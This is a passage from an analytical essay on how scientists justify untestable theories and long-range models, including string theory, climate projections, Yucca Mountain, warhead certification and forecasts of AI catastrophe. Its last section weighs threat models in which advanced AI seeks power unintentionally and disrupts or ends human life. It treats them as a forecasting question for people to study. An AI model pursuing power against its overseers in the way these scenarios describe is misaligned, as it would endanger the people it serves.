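Dellsén suggests four things that make scientists more likely to find a rival theory: a subject that isn't too alien to ordinary thought, a willingness to consider new ideas, a large and skilled community, and plenty of time. Many able physicists have worked on string theory for decades, but few subjects are further from everyday experience than ten-dimensional space. Supporters and critics of string theory disagree about whether the field is willing to consider new ideas. The physicist Lee Smolin blames groupthink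 and career pressures for the shortage of alternatives. If he is right, the failure to find them is weak evidence that none exist.

Dawid's argument can also undermine itself if people take it as a reason to stop looking for rival theories. Failure to find rivals is hardly evidence unless somebody funds a serious search for them. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) defends developing many competing theories. In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (2020), Dawid agrees that his approach is a reason to pursue rival research programmes and not to suppress them.

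### A predictive record, one level up

This is why Dawid needs the earlier successes of particle physics. If physicists were bad at finding alternatives, their favoured theories would often have failed when experimenters tested them. A long run of successes would suggest that there were few alternatives to find.

Suppose such a record persuades the physicist to raise her starting probability that there are no rivals from 10 per cent to 50 per cent. Her confidence in the theory then rises from 18 per cent to 50 per cent before any search. A search that finds no rival, with the original 30 per cent chance of missing one, raises it further to about 72 per cent. If the chance of missing a rival is 95 per cent, the search raises her confidence only to 51 per cent. In both cases the record raises her confidence more than the search does.

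Even in the extreme case of string theory, much of the trust comes from the predictive record of a method of choosing theories, rather than the theory's own record. Each time physicists trust a theory because it has no known rivals, they are in effect predicting that it will pass its tests, and others can later check that prediction.

Dawid's method should be judged only on theories that lacked known rivals. Nobody seems to have checked how all of these theories turned out, so the choice of examples matters. The Higgs mechanism is a good example. General relativity is not, according to *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021), because Einstein was checking his ideas against Mercury's orbit as he developed them, and other theories were available. Ellis and Silk list elegant theories that failed, such as Fred Hoyle's theory that the universe has always looked much the same.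 But Hoyle's theory had a well-known rival, the Big Bang, so its failure doesn't count against Dawid's method.

String theorists' own record is also discouraging. Rovelli says they wrongly predicted, among other things, new particles at energies the Large Hadron Collider could reach. String theory is flexible enough to accommodate these failures, but he argues that each one should still lower the theory's probability, since a success would have raised it.

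A track record based on the Higgs mechanism may not carry over to string theory. String theory is much harder and less well understood, so physicists may be worse at judging what alternatives it has. Dawid thinks its unexpected explanations reduce this worry, because they suggest that physicists understand the subject well enough to notice such connections. But the connections might exist because the problems themselves are related, in which case another theory could explain them too.

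Dawid accepts that his method must itself be tested. Trust in it should rise if experiments confirm string theory and fall if they refute it. But some physicists use the same reasoning to support a multiverse, a vast collection of universes that we can never observe. Dawid admits that nobody can check whether the method works for claims that are untestable in principle, and he leaves open whether anyone should use it for them. Ellis, who had criticised him on this point, agreed with this assessment.

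### Working on a theory and acting on it

Cabrera thinks both sides have confused whether a theory is worth pursuing with whether it is worth believing. Scientists can reasonably pursue a theory they know to be false. Niels Bohr's early model of the atom was inconsistent, but it was well worth working on. Physicists with only one promising theory have good reason to continue with it, because further work might repair it or lead to a better one. Cabrera thinks Dawid's arguments are much more convincing as reasons to pursue a theory than as reasons to believe it.

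Dawid disagrees, arguing that physicists want to know what the universe is like, so learning that a theory is probably viable is valuable even if nobody can use it. He contrasts this with medicine, where researchers may care about an untested idea only because it helps them decide which treatment to develop, and they need to test that treatment before giving it to patients.

Dawid is right that the arguments can support believing a theory as well as working on it, but his contrast with medicine also shows why they rarely support acting on it by themselves. A 32 per cent chance that a theory is right could be enough reason for a physicist to spend ten years on it, but not to rely on it for the safety of a bridge. Rovelli writes that "no sensible person would entrust her life to a prediction of string theory". Even Polchinski's 98.5 per cent leaves about a 1 in 67 chance that the theory is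 wrong, and people would not board an aircraft with that chance of crashing.

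## How do climate scientists and nuclear engineers justify predictions they cannot wait for?

Governments already rely on models of the climate, buried nuclear waste and ageing warheads, and they must act before they can see whether the predictions come true. Physicists, by contrast, can work on string theory for decades without anyone having to rely on it.

People who build such models often say they have verified or validated them. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) objected to both words. The US Department of Energy had defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes and colleagues argued that nobody can determine this for a natural system, because natural systems are open, meaning that things the modeller left out or could not measure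 may affect the result. For instance, a hydrologist measures how easily water passes through rock at a few boreholes, then must choose values for blocks of rock that may be kilometres across.

A model that matches observations gains some support, which Oreskes and colleagues call confirmation, but it could still be wrong, as they accept any scientific hypothesis could be. They also warn that two errors in a model can cancel each other out, which is more useful for engineers to know.

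### Errors that cancel

Suppose a hydrologist wants to know how long polluted water would take to reach a well 18 kilometres away. The water's speed is

v = Ki / n,

where K measures how easily the rock lets water through, i is the slope of the water table, and n is the share of the rock's volume that consists of pores. If K is 0.5 metres a day, i is 0.002 and n is 0.2, the water moves about 1.8 metres a year and takes about 10,000 years to arrive.

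A hydrologist can adjust a groundwater model until it matches the water level in every borehole and still get the arrival time of pollution wrong. The levels depend on the ratio of the rain soaking into the ground to the ground's hydraulic conductivity, K. If the hydrologist assumes half the true value of each, the errors cancel in the water levels but not in the travel time, so the model predicts about 10,000 years for pollution that will arrive in about 5,000. Measuring how much rain soaks in would reveal the error, but taking more water-level readings would not.

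Hydrologists sometimes fit a model to half their data and test it on the other half to guard against overfitting. Oreskes and colleagues say that the model usually fails this test, and that the modellers then adjust it until it fits. The second half is then no longer a test. Leonard Konikow and other hydrologists rechecked models that had matched past data well and found that they often did very badly on later data. An error too small to detect in thirty years of measurements can also matter a great deal over ten thousand years.

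### Adequate for what?

The hydrologist's model would be good enough to predict the water level in a new borehole between two old ones, but not to predict when pollution will reach the well. The philosopher Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* that people should assess models by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose. Adequacy depends partly on who will use the model, how, and how large an error they can tolerate.

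This is a sensible standard, but someone still has to explain why a good match with today's measurements is a sign that a model is adequate for predicting the distant future. It also matters who chooses the purpose. Scientists planning the validation of models for Yucca Mountain, the proposed repository in Nevada, wanted models that were adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this assumes the regulations are adequate.

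Modellers may not know what others will use their models for. Wallis (2026) raises this problem for scientific data in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, using an example from research on microbes. A similar problem arises when a town planner uses a climate projection to size a storm drain, since the modellers may never have considered that use.

### Weather-like and climate-like tasks

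In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) distinguish weather-like from climate-like forecasting tasks. In weather-like tasks, forecasters can use the same system hundreds or thousands of times and compare each forecast with the outcome. In climate-like tasks they cannot, because the event happens only once or is so far off that the model will be obsolete before it happens. In *Clarity before Consensus*, Smith (2014) also finds climate-like questions in waste disposal and the care of nuclear weapons.

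Thompson and Smith call the world inside a simulation "model-land", where nothing can happen that the model cannot represent. For example, many economists and central banks used economic models with no financial sector. A banking collapse like the one in 2007 and 2008 may have been impossible in those models, so nobody could have used them to estimate its probability.

For weather-like tasks, Thompson and Smith recommend testing the model repeatedly on new data. For climate-like tasks, they want experts to judge how closely the model resembles reality and to say what it leaves out. Their example is a 2013 projection from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. About 90 per cent of the models' results for a high-emissions future showed warming of 2.6 to 4.8°C by late this century, but the IPCC's experts gave the actual warming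 only about a two-thirds chance of falling within that range. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range with a 90 per cent chance of being right would be about 1.7 times as wide, or roughly 1.8 to 5.6°C.

Nobody can check that judgement before the end of the century either, and some of the experts had worked on the models they were judging. But leaving the figure at 90 per cent would also have been a judgement, and a less believable one, because it assumes that the models share no important flaws. Planners often make that assumption when they need local forecasts. Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson (2016) argue in *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation* that expert judgement should play a central role in local forecasting too.

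Thompson and Smith say that nobody should judge simulations solely by "the plausibility of their underlying principles" or by how realistic they look. Thompson gave an example in a later book, which the political scientist Roger Pielke reviewed. Climate change might make winter storms stronger or weaker, and scientists have a sensible explanation for either result. The Arctic is warming quickly, which reduces the temperature contrast near the ground and should weaken storms. Higher up, the tropics are warming quickly, which increases the contrast and should strengthen them. Someone who trusted a model because its storm forecast made sense could have trusted one with the opposite forecast for the same reason.

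Thompson and Smith also warn of what they call the Hawkmoth Effect, in which a tiny error in a model's equations can eventually make its forecasts wildly wrong, even if the modeller knows the starting conditions perfectly. Eric Winsberg and other philosophers reply that the mathematics doesn't show that such failures are common or fast enough to matter. A model that cannot predict the weather on a particular day in 2099 may still get the planet's average temperature about right, and there is some evidence on this point.

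### How old climate projections turned out

Climate scientists have been publishing projections of global temperature since 1970, so some of their predictions can already be checked. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2001, with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten were consistent with observations, meaning that the gap between projected and observed warming was within the margin of error. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

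A projection can fail because the model is wrong about the climate, or because the modeller guessed wrongly how much greenhouse gas people would emit. Hausfather and colleagues separated the two by comparing the warming with the forcing, which is the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other human influences, in watts per square metre. They calculated

implied TCR = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing).

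Transient climate response (TCR) is the warming reached by the time carbon dioxide has gradually doubled, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing. Suppose a model predicted 0.3°C of warming per decade from forcing that grew by 0.6 watts per square metre per decade, but the real figures were 0.2°C and 0.4 watts. The temperature forecast was 50 per cent too high, but dividing warming by forcing and multiplying by 3.7 gives a TCR of 1.85°C in both cases, so the model was right about how much the climate warms for a given forcing.

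By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best known is James Hansen's from 1988, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. Under the scenario he thought most plausible, it overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent, but that scenario had forcing growing 27 per cent faster than it did. Allowing for that difference, Hansen's model still seems to have overestimated the climate's response by about a fifth, which is within the margin of error.

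Hausfather and colleagues applied the correction to every projection, so it did not only excuse failures. It also counted against J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection, whose temperature forecast was one of the most accurate. Mitchell had assumed that the air warms at once, without the delay that the oceans cause, which made the projected warming too high. He had also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which lowered it. The two errors largely cancelled, like those in the hydrologist's model, but they might not have cancelled if people had used his model to predict warming under different emissions.

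This is still an impressive record. In the early 1970s many scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so a forecast of warming could easily have failed. But the record mostly supports the basic physics that old and new models share, because the old models were much simpler than today's and Hausfather and colleagues tested only average global temperature. The margins of error were also wide enough that models with quite different sensitivities could pass, and those models can disagree widely about 2100.

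### When models agree

Modelling centres around the world run their climate models on the same scenarios and compare the results in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Agreement among dozens of these models is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because many share code or ideas. Centres in Britain, France and Italy use the same ocean model, an Australian model uses the British model's atmosphere component, and scientists who write their own code still read the same papers as everyone else.

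The effect of this can be calculated. If any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the average of N equally good models is as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 37 models and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. With a thousand models it would still be only about three.

Climate models share some errors. Between 1979 and 2014, the surface of the Southern Ocean and of the south-eastern tropical Pacific cooled. *Km-scale coupled simulation and model–observation SST trend discrepancy* contrasts this with a typical run from the CMIP models, in which warming covers the tropical Pacific and the far south hardly cools. A newer, more detailed model called ICON reproduced the observed pattern, but only one run was available, and its match might be partly luck.

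Modellers can also make their models agree by adjusting them. A team at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Germany tuned one model so that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, in the middle of the range that other evidence suggested. This was a reasonable way to build a useful model, but its result is not new evidence for 3°C.

Scientists can reduce the problem by giving each family of related models one vote, or by giving more weight to models that match observations. Jiang and Shi (2026) took the second approach in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, weighting 37 models by how well they fit past temperatures. The results of such weighting have turned out to depend heavily on how typical those temperatures were.

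### The models that ran too hot

Several models in the latest generation, CMIP6, warmed surprisingly fast. In some of them, doubling carbon dioxide eventually warmed the planet by more than 5°C. The average of all the CMIP6 models warmed about 25 per cent faster than the real world had since 1970. The IPCC therefore made its own assessment of future warming in its 2021 report instead of relying on the plain average. Hausfather and others later proposed keeping only the models whose transient climate response (the warming at the time carbon dioxide doubles, if it rises by 1 per cent a year) fell within the IPCC's likely range.

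*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) points out that scientists gave less weight to some "hot" models when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables, and treats this as an example of judging adequacy for purpose. A model that warms too fast may be unreliable for predicting when the world will pass 2°C but still useful for predicting where more rain will fall once it does.

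The planet has since warmed faster than many scientists expected. In December 2025, Hausfather compared three generations of models with observations in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*. Over the previous 15 years, the world had warmed by about 0.4°C per decade, compared with roughly 0.2°C for much of the period since 1970. The older generations matched observations better over the whole period, but the full CMIP6 set, including the hot models, matched them better over the last two decades. Hausfather suspected that natural variation explained part of the recent rise and thought it too early to say whether the hot models were right.

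Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* that natural variation, including cool conditions in the eastern Pacific, hid some of the warming in the period scientists had used to screen the models. Some of the main studies had used temperatures from 1981 to 2014. Gyuleva and colleagues used a statistical method to remove the effect of this variation and extended the data to 2024. They concluded that the earlier estimates of TCR were about 0.3°C too low.

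They also tested the models against the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy arriving from the sun and the energy leaving the Earth. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* reports that the imbalance rose from an average of 0.79 watts per square metre in 2006–18 to 1.12 in 2013–25, faster than models had projected. The models that best matched satellite measurements of reflected sunlight and outgoing heat tended to have a high TCR. Gyuleva and colleagues estimated TCR at 1.9 to 2.6°C, compared with the IPCC's earlier range of 1.2 to 2.4°C. Aris (2026) reports in *The world is on track to warm 25% more* that their best estimate is 2.25°C, against the IPCC's 1.8°C.

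Other scientists welcomed the removal of natural variation, but the climate scientist Drew Shindell was not yet convinced that the radiation measurements are a good way to grade models. The new range appears to be the overlap between the results of the temperature and radiation tests. That overlap shrinks as the two tests disagree more, so a narrow range is not a sign of certainty. No model matched both tests when Gyuleva and colleagues used temperatures since 1981 and radiation since 2001, and only one family of models did when they used the same period for both.

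The scientists who gave less weight to the hot models based on the temperature record may have been too hasty. Three decades of global temperatures are a short record for judging models, because the Pacific can stay unusually cool or warm for much of that time.

### A million years at Yucca Mountain

Waste engineers have no earlier repositories to compare with their projections, so they rely more on testing the parts. In 2008 the US Department of Energy applied to bury 70,000 tonnes of waste in the dry volcanic rock of Yucca Mountain, about 300 metres below the surface and 300 metres above the water table. Regulators had first asked for predictions covering 10,000 years. A court rejected that limit in 2004 because the National Academy of Sciences had advised that the highest radiation doses might come much later. The department then had to estimate doses for a million years.

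The US Department of Energy predicted radiation doses from its proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, with a chain of component models, each using the results of the one before. One model estimated how much rain would seep down to the tunnels. Others estimated how fast water would corrode the titanium shields and nickel-alloy canisters, how fast the waste would dissolve, and how it would travel through the rock. The last calculated the dose to a hypothetical person who lives 18 kilometres away and drinks two litres of well water a day. Almost 400 of the quantities in these models were uncertain, so engineers ran the chain with 300 combinations of values. They also modelled earthquakes, volcanic activity and canisters with manufacturing faults.

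The highest average dose was about 0.24 millirem a year in the first 10,000 years and about 2 millirem a year in the rest of the million years. The legal limits for those periods were 15 and 100 millirem a year. Americans receive about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

Some of the numbers came from laboratory tests, in which engineers kept samples of the canister alloy in hot, salty water for more than five years and found that it lost a few millionths of a millimetre a year. At that rate, a wall 2.5 centimetres thick would lose less than a centimetre in a million years. Geologists also studied a natural analogue at Peña Blanca in Mexico, where uranium ore has lain in similar rock above the water table for millions of years and most of the uranium has stayed near the deposit. But no million-year-old sample of the alloy exists, because metallurgists developed it in the 1980s.

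Where there was too little evidence, the department asked experts for probabilities, a method called expert elicitation. Ten experts studied the region's old volcanoes and estimated the chance that molten rock would break into the repository. Their combined estimate was about 1 in 60 million per year, or a little under 2 per cent over a million years. The rules allowed engineers to ignore anything less likely than 1 in 100 million per year, so the experts' judgement kept volcanoes in the model.

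In 2002 the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, an independent federal body, called the technical basis for the department's estimates at that stage "weak to moderate". The state of Nevada doubted that anyone would install the titanium shields, which the department planned to add about a century after the first waste arrived. Oreskes and colleagues had already criticized the plan for testing the models. That plan stated that "models can never be validated, therefore validation is a process of building confidence". It also described the first step of validation as developing a strategy for demonstrating compliance, as if it were already known that the site would comply.

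The critics were right that some assumptions were fragile. In the 1990s, Los Alamos scientists found chlorine-36 in the mountain at the depth of the repository, in amounts that suggested it came from bomb tests in the 1950s and 1960s. If it did, some water had travelled 300 metres down in less than 50 years, much faster than early models implied. Another team later tried to confirm the result and could not. But the episode shows why the parts of a model are worth testing separately, since nobody would have found this problem by looking at the final dose.

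The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff concluded in 2014 that the assessment met the safety requirements for the period after closure. By then the Obama administration had abandoned the project, and the commission never decided whether to license it.

### Warheads that nobody explodes

The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in September 1992, after conducting more than a thousand. Its weapons laboratories must still tell the president every year whether the warheads would work. To judge this, they compare margins with uncertainties.

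In a modern warhead, a first explosion has to release enough energy to set off a second, larger one. The margin, M, is the energy designers expect from the first explosion minus the minimum needed to set off the second. The uncertainty, U, covers possible errors in both figures. Designers want M/U to be comfortably above 1.

Suppose a laboratory expects a warhead's first explosion to release 10 units of energy and thinks 7 are needed, and that each figure could be wrong by 1 unit. Then the margin M is 3, the uncertainty U is 2 in the worst case, and the ratio M/U is 1.5. If the warhead ages so that the laboratory expects only 9 units and is less sure of that figure, M falls to 2 and U might rise to 2.5. The ratio is now 0.8, so the first explosion could be too weak. The laboratory can reduce U by doing more research, or increase M, for instance by replacing the warhead's tritium gas more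 often.

Past nuclear tests show roughly how much energy the second explosion needs, and they let designers check their simulations. A simulation that reproduces many old tests without separate adjustments for each is much more credible than one tuned to a single test. Laboratories also run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. To study ageing, for example, scientists mixed a much faster-decaying form of plutonium into their samples, so that a few years in the laboratory would simulate decades of ageing in a warhead.

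In 1987, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory told Congress that about a third of the nuclear weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed test explosions after entering service to find or fix problems. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the same laboratory, replied that most of these problems had occurred in designs that nobody had thoroughly tested beforehand. If Kidder was right, the United States can do without test explosions as long as it keeps its warheads close to thoroughly tested designs. Climate scientists cannot similarly keep the climate close to the conditions they have tested their models on.

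### Useless arithmetic?

Despite these differences, scientists in all three fields test parts of a model when they cannot test the whole, and they study the closest available cases, such as past warming, ancient uranium deposits and past nuclear explosions. The more careful scientists also state what the model is for and widen the range of possible results to allow for what it leaves out.

The coastal geologist Orrin Pilkey and his daughter Linda Pilkey-Jarvis, also a geologist, think this is often not enough. In their 2007 book *Useless Arithmetic*, they argue that complicated models of nature give officials a false sense of certainty, and they include Yucca Mountain among their targets. Their main examples are beaches. Engineers have long used a formula called the Bruun rule to predict how far a shoreline will retreat as the sea rises:

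retreat = S × W / H,

where S is the rise in sea level, and W and H are the width and height of the part of the beach and seabed that waves reshape. If the sea rises by 0.3 metres, W is 500 metres and H is 10 metres, the shore should retreat 15 metres. But the rule assumes that sand moves only towards the sea or away from it. On many real coasts, currents carry a lot of sand along the shore, and a new harbour wall a few kilometres away may matter more than the rising sea.

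The Pilkeys say that modellers hide such problems by adjusting their models to fit the past, and that officials accept the results because they need a number to justify spending. When towns pumped new sand onto their beaches, it often washed away sooner than the models predicted. The Pilkeys would rather use models to predict only the direction and rough size of a change, and learn from what happened on neighbouring beaches.

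Coastal engineers reply that some projects have done well. Miami Beach received sand in the late 1970s and kept most of it for decades. They add that a town has to decide how much sand to buy, and that an official without a model will still be guessing, from assumptions nobody can inspect. Oreskes and colleagues, who share many of the Pilkeys' worries, still value models for exploring "what if" questions and for showing which measurements are most needed. Thompson and Smith also deny that the only choice is between trusting a model and having nothing, though they think it is nonsense to use a misleading forecast just because it is the best available.

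The Pilkeys' objection is strongest for beaches, where engineers can test it. New sand often lasts only a few years, so they could compare hundreds of forecasts with outcomes, and with a simple guess based on neighbouring beaches. If the models did no better than the guess, towns should stop paying for them. Nobody can run this test for a repository, but its engineers have a margin for error that a coastal town may lack. If a house stands 16 metres from the sea and the model predicts a retreat of 15 metres, the house could be lost even if the prediction is only slightly too low. At Yucca Mountain the estimated dose for the distant future was about a fiftieth of the limit, so the repository could still be safe enough even if the estimate were badly wrong. This margin is less reassuring if the waste could escape in a way that nobody has included in the model.

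## Can forecasting records settle disputes about unprecedented events?

Waste engineers could compare their estimated doses with a legal limit and with natural radiation. People who argue about whether AI could cause a catastrophe have no similar standard for comparison, and their estimates are much further apart. Rose Hadshar included several in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group. One forecaster put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2120 at 0.0005 per cent. Another gave a 10 per cent chance that it will either do that or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

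The people who worry most usually offer a detailed causal argument. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set one out in steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps were right. He thought it 65 per cent likely that by 2070 people would be able to build AI systems that can plan and act with great skill, and 80 per cent likely that they would have strong incentives to do so. He gave a 40 per cent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than versions that look attractive but seek power in ways nobody intended. Finally, he gave a 65 per cent chance that some of these systems would go on to do serious damage, perhaps more than a trillion dollars' worth. Together these give

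0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14.

Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or permanent ruin) at about 5 per cent, and later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Sceptics doubt probability estimates for unprecedented events because nobody has a record of predicting similar events. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a sceptical view in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

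### Experts with one big theory

The best-known evidence on expert forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Starting in the 1980s, he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics and compared them with what happened. He called experts who explained most things with one big theory hedgehogs, and those who drew on many small ideas and doubted all of them a little foxes. The foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts about their own subjects, perhaps because knowing more helped them find more reasons to believe a favourite theory. Simple rules that extended past trends did better than either group.

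Tetlock's finding that hedgehogs, people who rely on one big theory, make worse forecasts is an average over many people and theories, so it is only weak evidence against any particular theory. It doesn't justify ignoring the people most worried about AI, even if they are hedgehogs. The view that AI will spread slowly and stay under control, like earlier technologies, is also one big theory, so the finding applies to it too.

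Tetlock's evidence also covers fairly short periods. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he wrote that the accuracy of his experts "declined toward chance five years out". Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, quotes this passage in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. He also mentions a later study in which experts scored well on forecasts 25 years ahead, with a Brier score of 0.07. But the study deliberately chose things that seldom change, so someone who always predicted no change would also have scored well.

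From 2011 Tetlock helped run a team in a forecasting competition for American intelligence agencies. He called the most accurate 2 per cent of its members superforecasters. They have an excellent record, but mostly on political and economic questions whose answers could be known within a year or two.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, brought superforecasters together with specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. From June to October, the 169 participants made forecasts about threats to humanity. They first worked alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the combined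 groups argued again before everyone submitted new forecasts.

The organisers could not pay people for being right about 2100, so for questions about the years after 2030 they rewarded those who best predicted the other participants' answers. They also gave prizes for persuasive written arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the typical specialist gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction (a population below 5,000) from any cause by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Hadshar reports that the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For a disaster in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12 per cent and about 2 per cent.

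Four months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already think when events are unlikely to prove them embarrassingly wrong soon. The paper also reports that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. This makes the dispute hard to settle. As with the two corrosion models, the next few years cannot show who is right about 2100 if both sides expect much the same from those years.

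Participants who were better at guessing other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. This may be only weak evidence for the lower estimates, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. They are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so we would expect them to predict each other's answers well.

The specialists were not a random sample of their fields either. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Experts without a strong interest in existential risk may also have been less willing to spend dozens of hours debating it.

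In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour. Under that assumption, the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from about 0.2 per cent to 1 per cent, and the specialists raised theirs from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. So most of the disagreement remained even when everyone assumed that AI would become very capable. The two sides disagreed mainly about what such systems would do, or what people would let them do.

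### What had happened by 2025

The organisers have since checked the 38 forecasts, out of 172, whose outcomes they knew. Both groups had underestimated AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, but the superforecasters had done so by more. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. The specialists had also given higher probabilities to the scores that language models reached on three written tests:

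| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists. That would be strong evidence if the four results were independent, but all of them depend on how quickly language models improved. If they amount to a single test, the ratio is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

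The superforecasters were closer on green technology, though both groups were far too optimistic. The superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual participants were no more accurate than a rule that always predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

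The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. Someone who planned to trust the forecasters with the best records would therefore have found them on both sides of the dispute. Sempere's own forecasting group, Samotsvety, also has a strong record, and it expects AI to transform the world sooner than the tournament's superforecasters did. A correlation may still appear when more of the forecasts come due in 2030.

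Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most people, had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

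Forecasts one year ahead look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with year-end scores. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the best system scored 40.7. On a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

These results are a good reason to listen to AI specialists about how fast AI will improve but a much weaker reason to believe them about extinction. A specialist could predict every test score correctly and still be wrong about whether a very capable system would want to harm anyone.

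### Twenty quiet years

A forecaster who ignores rare disasters can have an excellent record for a long time. In Sempere's example, a catastrophe such as a pandemic has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 2 per cent every year and another says 0 per cent. In a year without a catastrophe, the first gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and the second gets a perfect 0, even though the first is right about the risk. This continues until a catastrophe happens, which takes about 50 years on average.

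The gap between the forecasters' scores stays small even if the catastrophe happens once in 50 years: the better forecaster averages 0.0196 and the worse one 0.0200. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0 per cent for an event that happens is only slightly worse than a forecast of 2 per cent, although being certain that the event could not happen is a much more serious mistake.

The likelihood ratio shows how little the quiet years are worth. If the yearly risk really is 2 per cent, the chance of 20 years without a catastrophe is

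0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

If one forecaster puts the annual risk of an unprecedented event at 2 per cent and another puts it at zero, twenty years without the event are about 1.5 times as likely if the second forecaster is right. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should now give the second a 60 per cent chance. It would take about 148 years without the event for the ratio to reach 20 to 1.

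This also applies to much more alarming forecasts. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wrote in November 2026 that there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that misaligned AI would disrupt ordinary life within a year, through deaths or wars for example. A quiet year would favour a forecast of 0 per cent over his by only 1.25 to 1, because a quiet year is certain if the 0 per cent forecast is right and still has an 80 per cent chance if his is. Many people will nevertheless say that Shlegeris was wrong if the year passes quietly.

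Extinction makes the problem worse because nobody would be left to correct the scores. Sempere points out that a warning may also lead people to reduce the danger, which then makes the person who gave it seem to have been wrong.

### Endpoints and paths

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answers requests for a forecasting record differently. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that an endpoint can be easy to predict even when the path to it is not. For example, anybody can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. Similarly, they think that if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build an AI system far more intelligent than people, it will kill everyone, even though nobody can predict how AI will develop year by year.

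Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an endpoint is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it. A canister can be likely to leak even if each way it might leak is improbable, and the same could be true of losing control of AI. But we are confident that ice will melt because people have seen a great deal of ice melt, and because the theory of heat explains why almost every path leads to that result. Nobody has seen what happens after people build a superhuman AI system, so Yudkowsky and Soares must show by argument alone that nearly all paths lead to the same outcome. Carlsmith, who accepts much of their reasoning, found several points at which things could turn out well.

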